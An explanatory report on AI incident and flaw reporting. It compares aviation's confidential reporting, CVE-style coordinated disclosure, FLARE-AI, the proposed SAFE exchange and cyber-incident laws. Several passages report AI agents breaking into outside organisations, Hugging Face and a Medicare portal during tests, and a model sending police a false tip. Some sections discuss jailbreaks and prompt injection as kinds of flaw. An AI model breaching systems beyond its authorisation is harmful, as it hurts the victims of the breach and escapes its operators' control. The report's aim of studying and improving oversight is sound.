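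In August 2023, the head of the railways' trade association wrote to the government about the largest companies' participation in C3RS. Railway Age's *AAR* quotes a statement that the companies would join while keeping their internal programmes. In January 2024, Norfolk Southern agreed to a pilot for about 1,000 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024). A later investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, summarised in *Freight Railroads Don't Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*, found that only Norfolk Southern and BNSF had begun even limited trials. A federal working group meant to encourage other companies to join had disbanded.

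Having NASA receive the reports was therefore not enough. If an AI reporting system needs each developer's permission before its employees can take part, it could easily end up like C3RS, with many small members and none of the companies that matter most.

### Who would play NASA's part

In the United States, the usual candidate to run such a system is NIST, the federal standards agency. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub run by NIST in *Message Incoming*, written for the Federation of American Scientists. NIST works closely with companies but does not regulate them, and it has long analysed reports of software vulnerabilities. They also considered CISA, the cybersecurity agency, but doubted that it had the expertise to deal with harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI help with biological weapons.

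The hub would accept reports from companies, researchers and the public about incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them. The form would allow detailed reports but require very little information, and people could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The authors estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

Their proposal offers companies no immunity, but contributors might get earlier or fuller access to others' reports. A contributor could refuse to share its own reports with the others, but it would then lose this access unless it let the hub circulate a redacted version. This is a sensible reward for a company that wants to learn from its competitors' failures, but less attractive to one that mainly worries about what its own report might reveal.

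The hub also differs from ASRS in how it could share reports, which would worry a cautious lawyer. Its staff could pass them to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, though the authors want steps to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily. NASA passes on only reports of crimes and accidents, and the FAA has promised not to look at the rest. If the hub's staff could pass on any report that seemed relevant, NIST's lack of enforcement powers would be much less reassuring.

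Finding analysts would be difficult too. Nobody has 30 years' experience of investigating language models, and many of the people who understand them best work for the companies whose reports they would be reading. The hub could begin with machine-learning engineers, security analysts and specialists in fields such as medicine. Investigating the recipe assistant's mistakes over allergies, for example, might require both an engineer and a doctor.

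The idea has had some support in Congress. In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act, a bill to create a public database of AI safety and security incidents. Robusto backed the bill in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later memo for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Another bill, which would have required a report on setting up such a database, passed a House committee in September 2024. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, the United States had not enacted any of its proposals for reporting incidents with general-purpose AI.

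### Employees or companies

ASRS depends on people with first-hand knowledge of an incident, and AI incidents also involve such people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. An engineer who makes an error like that is in much the same position as a pilot who mishears a clearance. An honest account of how it happened would help other developers that run similar tests.

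But the engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not help her. She is more likely to worry about losing her job or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Her employer could promise not to punish her, as railways do in C3RS, but the largest railways were reluctant to make that promise, and AI developers might be too.

Croxton and colleagues would protect employees from retaliation by law, as with whistleblowers. They cite reports that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from speaking out. The protection is worth having, but it would make the hub a different kind of system from ASRS, which is not for whistleblowing, according to Hooey's presentation. A pilot who reports a misheard clearance is admitting a mistake and usually isn't accusing anyone. If a hub became known as the place to report one's employer, companies would be less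 willing to encourage their staff to use it for ordinary mistakes. Separate systems for learning and accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest, would help.

Companies can contribute more than any one employee because they hold the logs and can change the product, but they are much harder to disguise. NASA can remove an airline's name from a report about a misheard clearance because the same thing could have happened at any airline. If an analyst wrote that "a developer's agents escaped from a security test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models", most readers in the field would immediately think of OpenAI and Hugging Face. The leading developers have the same problem as the small railway. Removing enough detail to hide them might also remove what other developers need to know.

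Deployers would be easier to keep anonymous than developers, because there are thousands of them. NASA's form, which asks for the type of aircraft but not its registration, could serve as a guide. A similar system for AI could publish the model's name and exact version but omit the name of the business that used it. The supermarket could then report the forgotten allergies as a problem with "a retailer's recipe assistant", and the company with the meal planner would learn that the model they both use has a flaw. The report would still identify the developer, but someone else could file it. Confidential reporting may therefore work better for the many businesses that use foundation models than for the few that train them.

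### What immunity would be worth

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubted that politicians could persuade voters to accept immunity for AI companies after the break-ins of summer 2026. Flores is probably right about broad immunity, but the FAA's version might be easier to defend because it excludes crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. An AI equivalent could exclude any incident that injured someone. A regulator that already has discretion over when to impose penalties might be able to offer such immunity without new legislation, since the FAA's waiver works in roughly that way.

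The terms would need some adapting. If a regulator had applied the FAA's ten-day limit to the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic could have met it by reporting to the regulator on the day it told the police, nine days after it discovered the tip. But under the FAA's rule, the ten days can also begin when someone should have known. A critic could argue that Anthropic should have noticed the tip in July, in which case the deadline had passed long before. The five-year condition would be even harder to adapt. It makes sense for a single pilot, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests might be ineligible almost permanently after one finding against it.

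A more basic problem is that companies may gain little from a regulator's forgiveness. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace has broken a rule and could lose the right to fly, but many AI near misses break no reporting rule, so the regulator may have no penalty to waive. According to state officials cited in GovAI's brief, even the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting. Companies may be more afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity, which the FAA's waiver doesn't cover.

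This may be one reason GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses. Immunity becomes more valuable once companies can be punished for failing to report.

Flores also asked whether such a system can work when outsiders can't see the failures. An air traffic controller can see on radar that a plane is in the wrong place, even if its pilot doesn't report it. Nobody outside an AI developer has such a view of its tests. GovAI writes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. A developer that doubts anyone will find out about a failure has less reason to report it in exchange for protection.

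The evidence from the railways is more encouraging. Managers don't know about most close calls, yet workers reported them. At one railway, only 8–10% of C3RS reports concerned violations that managers already knew about and might punish. So people do sometimes report mistakes that nobody else has noticed, perhaps because they want someone to fix the problem. But these were individual workers, whereas a company has to get a disclosure past its lawyers, investors and public relations staff, some of whom may see no advantage in volunteering it.

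Outsiders can also see some AI failures when the failures reach their own systems. Flores points out that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack by 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. If victims could report to the same body as developers, a developer would have to consider that a victim might report first. ASRS already matches reports of the same event from different people. Doing this for AI would give analysts a fuller account and make it riskier for developers to stay silent.

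### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed attempt to copy ASRS for AI comes from industry. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. All five belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE reported that the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

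Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would have to report certain incidents and near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the incidents, which include an AI system getting into someone else's system without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would have to report these even if the model treated the situation as a simulation.

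The draft sets a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe.

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
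| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Members would also have to preserve the evidence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), from a technology company newsletter, counts nine categories of evidence, including prompts, records of what the agent did, its tools and permissions, and any human approvals. TinyFish worries that institutions relying on the list would not see events that lack this evidence. That could happen with open-weight models that people run privately, but the list should mostly make events at SAFE's own members easier to see, because members would have to keep records they might otherwise have deleted.

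SAFE would analyse the reports, look for safeguards that failed repeatedly and recommend improvements. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to run on their own systems. A company could add a test to its software and run it every time the model changed, which could be more useful than a newsletter like *CALLBACK*, whose lessons pilots have to remember.

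The comparison with aviation is looser than SAFE's supporters suggest. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software surrounding an agent is like a flight recorder, and that experts could use its data to investigate accidents as they do in ASRS. But ASRS excludes accidents and relies mainly on reports people write in their own words. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which the NTSB conducts. SAFE asks for the full technical record of an event, as an accident investigation would, and offers the kind of confidentiality that ASRS gives to pilots' accounts.

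SAFE doesn't offer the same protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft, under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and notes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a member had preserved. Confidentiality would also often be short-lived, because a company that publishes its findings after 30 days can hardly remain unidentified.

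The drafters are counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But a company filing a SAFE report might be describing its own misconduct, while a security firm that warns others about a hacker is usually describing someone else's.

Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance, with no single company in control, but the system would be built around its members. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident from the start, because the categories will be hard to change once members have built their systems around them. He accepts that industry can build faster than governments,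 and he doesn't want to turn SAFE into an international agency.

He would also make the lessons public by default while keeping the reports confidential. Any exceptions should be narrow and time-limited, and the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. ASRS follows this practice, with a database and newsletter open to everyone. Publication matters even more for foundation models, because a small business using an open-weight model may never join an alliance but could face the same flaw as its members.

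When Flores asked what SAFE could offer without immunity or outside visibility, Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record. This benefit is modest, but it doesn't depend on the largest developers. Most of SAFE's potential reporters are businesses that use or secure AI systems, including banks, software companies and security firms, and they could compare failures that each would otherwise investigate alone. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

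## Flaw reports, identifiers and the cybersecurity example

Pilots who write to NASA describe things that have already happened, but in computer security people also report flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Over three decades, the industry has developed a routine for this called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed time. Some researchers want to extend this routine to AI, while others think AI is too different.

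### From private report to public fix

Suppose the supermarket's website runs on shop software that thousands of retailers use, and a researcher finds a way to read other customers' addresses. Security specialists call this a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes what normally happens next.

The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. She may use a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, or a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. She commonly gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before she publishes the details.

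When the vendor accepts the report, it reserves a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2023-25661, for example, is a flaw in TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. The CVE Program authorises large vendors such as Microsoft and Apple to issue numbers for their own products. If a vendor has no such authority or ignores the researcher, she can get a number from an independent issuer and publish the flaw without the vendor's help.

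The flaw also receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much this would harm a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The address leak would score high on confidentiality but might not affect availability. Finally, the vendor releases a patch, usually with a security advisory and the public CVE record, and the retailers have to install it.

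The 90-day period is a compromise. Attackers also read advisories, and Mosk cites research in which attacks on a vulnerability increased by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. But vendors would have less reason to hurry if flaws were never published, and other research has found that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches.

### What a shared identifier makes possible

A CVE number lets the researcher, the vendor and the supermarket's security team know that they are discussing the same flaw, even if they have never spoken to each other. Software that scans the supermarket's computers for missing patches can use the number too. McGregor pointed out in 2020 that other systems build on these numbers, for example to score severity, and that AI had no equivalent.

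Mosk's study depends on CVE numbers. He used them to combine vendors' advisories, severity scores and two catalogues of known attacks, covering 176,384 vulnerabilities published since January 2024. With the combined data, he could work out who found many of the flaws and whether attackers later exploited them. Nobody could do the same for jailbreaks, because two companies may record the same one differently, as a "safeguard bypass" or a "policy violation", with no shared identifier to connect their reports.

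### A system under strain

For about a day in April 2025, the CVE Program seemed likely to stop. The US government pays MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to run it, and the contract was about to expire. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but that nobody would add new CVEs after 16 April. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date.

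The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, has had a large backlog since early 2024. Its analysts add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began giving priority to those that could do the most widespread damage. It moved its backlog into a "not scheduled" category and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

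KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites a tracker that had counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The count by the security firm VulnCheck, which uses a slightly different method, had passed 100,000 the day before. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

Mosk studied one part of this surge. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, although the number exploited did not change. Mosk could not observe whether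 customers installed the patches.

So the vendors with the best tools seem to have coped, but the shared public database did not. Attackers are also getting faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported for The Record that hackers increasingly use AI to study newly released patches and attack organisations that have not installed them. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

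VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore argues that security teams should set priorities by severity score and also by whether attackers are using a flaw, whether their own systems are exposed and what an attack would cost the business. A registry of AI flaws would need the same information, and it would have to be ready for a large volume of machine-generated reports from the start.

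### What breaks for foundation models

The flaw in the shop software can probably be demonstrated on demand, but the recipe assistant might forget an allergy in only 3% of long conversations. If the developer replayed the reported conversation 20 times, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no failure (0.97 to the power of 20). The developer might then reject an accurate report. Checking a fix is also hard, because it would take about 300 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

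Reports can deal with this by giving a rate instead of a single example. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in which participants prepared statistically valid reports. They compared the model's behaviour with a written account of its intended use, and an independent panel settled disputes.

The lack of a clean fix is a more serious problem. A programmer can often repair the shop software by changing a few lines. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and retraining it to remember allergies could make it worse at something else, or only make the failure rarer. OpenAI excluded such problems from its bug bounty because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", according to Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. A 90-day deadline makes less sense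 if the developer may not have a fix by then.

Developers of hosted models have one advantage over software vendors. When they add a filter or replace the model, the change can reach every user at once, whereas each retailer has to install the patch for its shop software. This doesn't help with open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

A single flaw may also affect many developers, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. Security coordinators have some experience with this, because many products contain the same software library. They can usually check a list of a product's components to see whether it contains the library, but someone has to test each model to find out whether a jailbreak works on it.

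Models can also change without notice. If a developer updates a model after a researcher reports a flaw, the team that reads the report may not find the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version and how the person accessed the model. For example, someone might use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's coding tool. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

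Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing the flaw. The forgotten allergies could come from the model, a contractor's fine-tuning or the supermarket's instructions. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that teams inside companies tend to assume security is another team's job. They expect this to be worse with AI, where nobody has settled when the AI staff and the security staff should each be involved. Companies can pass responsibility for a report to each other even more easily than teams can.

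### Which flaws AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The policies that mentioned AI flaws treated different kinds very differently.

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
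|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that threaten their own systems and secrets, but they are more reluctant to accept reports of harmful model output. Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it applies poorly to the case of the man who used the recipe assistant's answer to poison his neighbour. Meta was concerned that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced".

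Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. Some companies, including OpenAI, offered a separate, unpaid channel for reporting them.

Payment probably affects what people look for. After Glasswing began, Mosk found that outside researchers who had worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. They seem to have moved to code where they still had a chance of finding flaws. If bounties pay for reports of flaws that let attackers steal data but not for reports of dangerous medical advice, skilled people have a good reason to concentrate on data theft.

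The study covers written policies up to August 2025, but companies can go further than their policies in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI.

### Whether existing processes can be adapted

Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their paper is about attacks, so it doesn't cover flaws that occur without an attacker, such as the forgotten allergies.

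They start from the purpose of CVE, which is to record that a particular product has a particular weakness. The main attacks on AI work against almost any model, so engineers would learn very little from an entry stating that another chatbot is open to jailbreaks. A record of which attacks people actually use, and against what kind of system, would be more useful. How much a weakness matters also depends on where the system is used. A vision system that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car but only annoying when it sorts apples at a checkout.

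The number of reports is another difficulty, because an attack on a model may consist of a single input with countless variations, whereas a software bug is in the code. Companies currently involve engineers, lawyers and communications staff when they disclose a serious vulnerability, and they could not do that for every harmful prompt. Reports are also harder to verify because developers often keep their models and data secret.

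To deal with these problems, Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give developers time to prepare. If the affected model is secret, someone could reproduce the underlying problem on a public model. An independent body would receive the sensitive reports, check that the reproduction was faithful and control access to the data. Bieringer and colleagues doubt that a national government should run this body, citing the CVE funding scare.

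Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view that the result matters more than the mechanism. On this view, if a chatbot reveals a customer's address, the company should fix the problem whether the attacker used a database command or a cleverly worded request. Most companies seem to agree. When policies defined an AI flaw by the security goal it violated, they accepted it 91% of the time. Piao and colleagues also note that the software industry has long sold insecure products and repaired them later, so imperfect fixes are not new. Anthropic expanded its bug bounty to cover attacks on its models' safeguards, hoping to improve those safeguards.

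The two sides disagree less than the phrase "doomed to fail" implies. Existing processes can handle a prompt injection that leaks data from one company's product, because the product has an owner, the harm is definite and the owner can usually change something. They are much less suited to a general weakness that many models share and nobody can remove. But the remedies in *Mind the Gap*, such as an independent repository, exact version numbers and delayed publication, are mostly adaptations of existing cybersecurity practices.

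The point about volume became more convincing in 2026. NIST can't keep up with ordinary software flaws, so a registry that gave every harmful prompt its own number would quickly become useless. A better registry would number each general flaw and attach the individual prompts as evidence, with access to the prompts limited to people who need them.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest AI equivalent to CVE. Each vulnerability has a unique number and a short description, and may have several reports attached. Entry 2023-V004, for example, concerns attackers getting past an AI malware detector. AVID also covers ethical and performance problems, so its definition of a vulnerability is broader than CVE's.

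The AI Incident Database might hold many records of the forgotten allergies, while AVID would need only one record of the underlying flaw. Linking these records would let a reader trace a hospital case to the flaw, then find other products that share it.

So far AVID is too small to do this. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, all from 2022 and 2023, and described AVID as focusing on the development phase rather than on deployed systems. Bieringer and colleagues counted 53 in June 2025. The CVE catalogue grew by about 130 entries a day that year. Large vendors issue CVE numbers as part of their normal work, and security products depend on those numbers. AVID relies on contributors, and a developer loses little by ignoring it.

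### FLARE-AI

The most ambitious attempt to connect these channels is FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI. It is an open-source reporting form that a group of researchers released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, CERT/CC, CISA, AVID and the AI Incident Database. They found five problems:

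- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- **Scope.** It was often unclear which flaws a system accepted, and the systems classified them in incompatible ways.
- **Information.** The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and many left out details that engineers need, such as the model's version.
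- **Sharing.** There was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
- **Illegal material.** Few systems warned people that merely possessing some evidence, such as child sexual abuse material, can be a crime.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The main disagreement was between people who report flaws, who wanted a short form, and those who receive the reports, who wanted more detail. Security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, which led to small but useful changes. For example, someone who doesn't know which model a product uses can now select "unknown" instead of guessing. The form also has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, which would suit a fault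 like the slightly salty recipes.

The finished form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

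The other two answers determine the type of report and which fields appear next. The forgotten allergies would probably be classed as a hazard at first, and as a real-world incident once a shopper was in hospital. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used to cause harm would be a vulnerability. Unlike many existing forms, this one doesn't require people to learn these distinctions before they can report a problem.

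At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read and a suggested list of recipients, which can include several developers, CERT/CC, CISA, AVID and the AI Incident Database. The person reporting decides who gets the file. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so attackers have no central store of unfixed flaws to steal. But nobody will notice a pattern across reports unless people also send them to a shared database.

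Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explained in their launch post, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the demonstration delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced the file and the list, and the person had to send the report themselves. It did not format reports for regulators. Longpre and colleagues also left to future work the flaws that spread when companies fine-tune a model, and whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

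### One jailbreak and three companies

Suppose a doctoral student discovers a jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As far as she knows, nobody has used it to cause harm.

With the separate channels that the two surveys describe, she would begin with Anthropic's form, which has five required fields. Google's form for AI vulnerabilities has eight or nine, but Google excluded jailbreaks from that programme and sent content problems elsewhere, so she might have to start again on another form. OpenAI had one form for its bug bounty, which did not cover this kind of flaw, and another for harmful content, with six to nine required fields. In total, she would fill in at least 19 required fields, many of them repeated, and follow three sets of rules about what she could publish.

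She might reasonably stop after the first form. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If she told only Anthropic, and Anthropic announced a fix two weeks later, attackers could try the jailbreak on the other two companies' models before those companies had heard of it. Even if she told all three, each might choose a different publication date.

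Reporting to everyone doesn't guarantee a response either. Piao and colleagues describe how an earlier research team reported one weakness in several companies' commercial language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

With a shared report, she would answer no, yes and no to the opening questions. She would list the three models with their versions and describe how she accessed each one. She could add that the jailbreak had worked in 41 of 100 attempts on the first model, 28 on the second and 9 on the third. She could also state when she planned to publish. All three developers and CERT/CC would receive the same file, and CERT/CC could help them agree on a date. If AVID also gave the flaw a number, a fourth developer could test its own model after publication, and the supermarket could cite the number when asking its supplier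 about the flaw.

In the July 2026 demonstration, she would still have had to send most of the copies herself. A shared report would also not settle what counts as a fix. One company might add a filter, another might retrain its model, and the third might decide that 9% was tolerable. A useful record would therefore need a separate status for each model version, preferably with a new success rate.

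Duplicate reports would also be a problem. Each FLARE-AI report has its own identifier, so two people who found the same jailbreak would create two reports with different identifiers, and someone would have to recognise that they described the same flaw. Security researchers suggested using software to detect similar reports, but Longpre and colleagues do not list this among their main design changes.

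### Legal protection for researchers

The student might also worry about being sued. To test a model's safeguards, she has to act much as an attacker would, which may break the company's terms of use. Many disclosure policies therefore contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. Unlike the waiver for pilots, which excuses their own mistakes, a safe harbour covers the testing that researchers do to find other people's mistakes.

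Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. Only 48 companies mentioned AI, so the 67% figure describes a small group. These figures imply that roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered researchers safe harbour.

The promise normally binds only the company that makes it. If the student tested the supermarket's recipe assistant, the developer's safe harbour would not stop the supermarket from suing her. Legislation could protect her more reliably, but current protections are narrow. Longpre and colleagues mention exemptions in US copyright law that allow some research on protected systems. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which is why FLARE-AI does not accept certain evidence.

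A company could object that broad protection would give anyone caught breaking into a system the excuse that they were doing research. Cybersecurity programmes deal with this by setting conditions in advance, such as which systems people may test and what they must avoid. AI would need different conditions, because if a safe harbour covers only "security vulnerabilities", a researcher can't be sure that it applies when she checks whether a recipe assistant gives dangerous advice or treats ethnic groups differently.

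Longpre and many of the same colleagues had worked on this problem before FLARE-AI, including in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. According to Zhu and colleagues, the group first argued that good-faith AI research deserved legal protection and that disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security ones. A safe harbour on those terms would protect both the person who found the forgotten allergies and the student with the jailbreak.

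## Reports required by law

Pilots who write to NASA and researchers who report flaws do so voluntarily, but governments also require some organisations to report failures. They required reports of hacks and data breaches long before the first AI laws. Experience with those older rules can show how short deadlines work in practice and what goes wrong when too many agencies ask for the same report.

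### Reporting a cyberattack

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing to report significant incidents in stages. Suppose staff at a large Belgian hospital find at 9 a.m. on a Monday that hackers have shut down its booking system. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the hospital must send the national authorities an early warning, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the attack could affect other countries. By Thursday morning, it must add a first assessment of the attack's severity. It then has a month to send a final report on the likely cause, the damage and the remedies. If the attack is still going on after that month, the hospital sends a progress report and finishes the final one later.

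Where possible, the authorities must respond within 24 hours of the early warning, and they must offer advice if the hospital asks for it. The hospital can also report near misses, but it doesn't have to. Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The stages exist because an organisation rarely understands an incident on the first day. Without them, the first report may come late, as it did in an AI case in Australia. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government, and Fischer and Presta report that it then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A rule like NIS2's would have required a short warning by the day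 after the discovery.

The United States passed a similar law in March 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Organisations in 16 critical sectors will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

They don't have to do so yet, because the duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. Congress wanted that rule by autumn 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A gap in its department's funding delayed CISA's meetings with industry, and by July 2026 it was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). A later Wiley article, *Last Call for Public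 Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, reported that CISA had sent the final rule to the White House budget office. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review there on 10 November.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. CIRCIA will add to these when it takes effect. Under the existing rules, a publicly traded bank has 36 hours to tell its banking regulator about a serious hack, and four business days to tell investors after deciding that the hack is material. The same people have to write both reports while they are still trying to get the hackers out.

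NIS2 and CIRCIA both require the victim of an attack to report it. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who won't report it. When an AI developer's agents break into another company, the developer may be the only party that knows what happened, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's agents. A reporting law for foundation models therefore has to cover the party whose AI caused the incident as well as the victim.

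### Do reporting laws reduce harm?

Some of the best evidence comes from Aniket Kesari's 2023 study of American data breach laws. All 50 states require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data, but states adopted their laws in different years and with different provisions. Kesari used these differences to estimate which provisions work. He measured harm by the rate at which people reported identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, in records that go back to 2000.

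His method, synthetic control, compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted it. He chooses the weights so that the mix's complaint rate matches the state's before the change. The difference between the two rates after the change is the estimated effect of the provision. If the mix then has 100 complaints per 100,000 people and the state has 90, the estimate is a 10% fall in complaints.

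Basic laws, which only require companies to notify consumers of a breach, had little effect. But complaints fell by 10.1% where companies also had to notify the state attorney general, and by 13.1% where states closed the "encryption loophole". This loophole had let companies not report the theft of encrypted data, in some places even if the thief also had the key. Complaints rose by about 4% under laws that made companies report even breaches that posed little risk.

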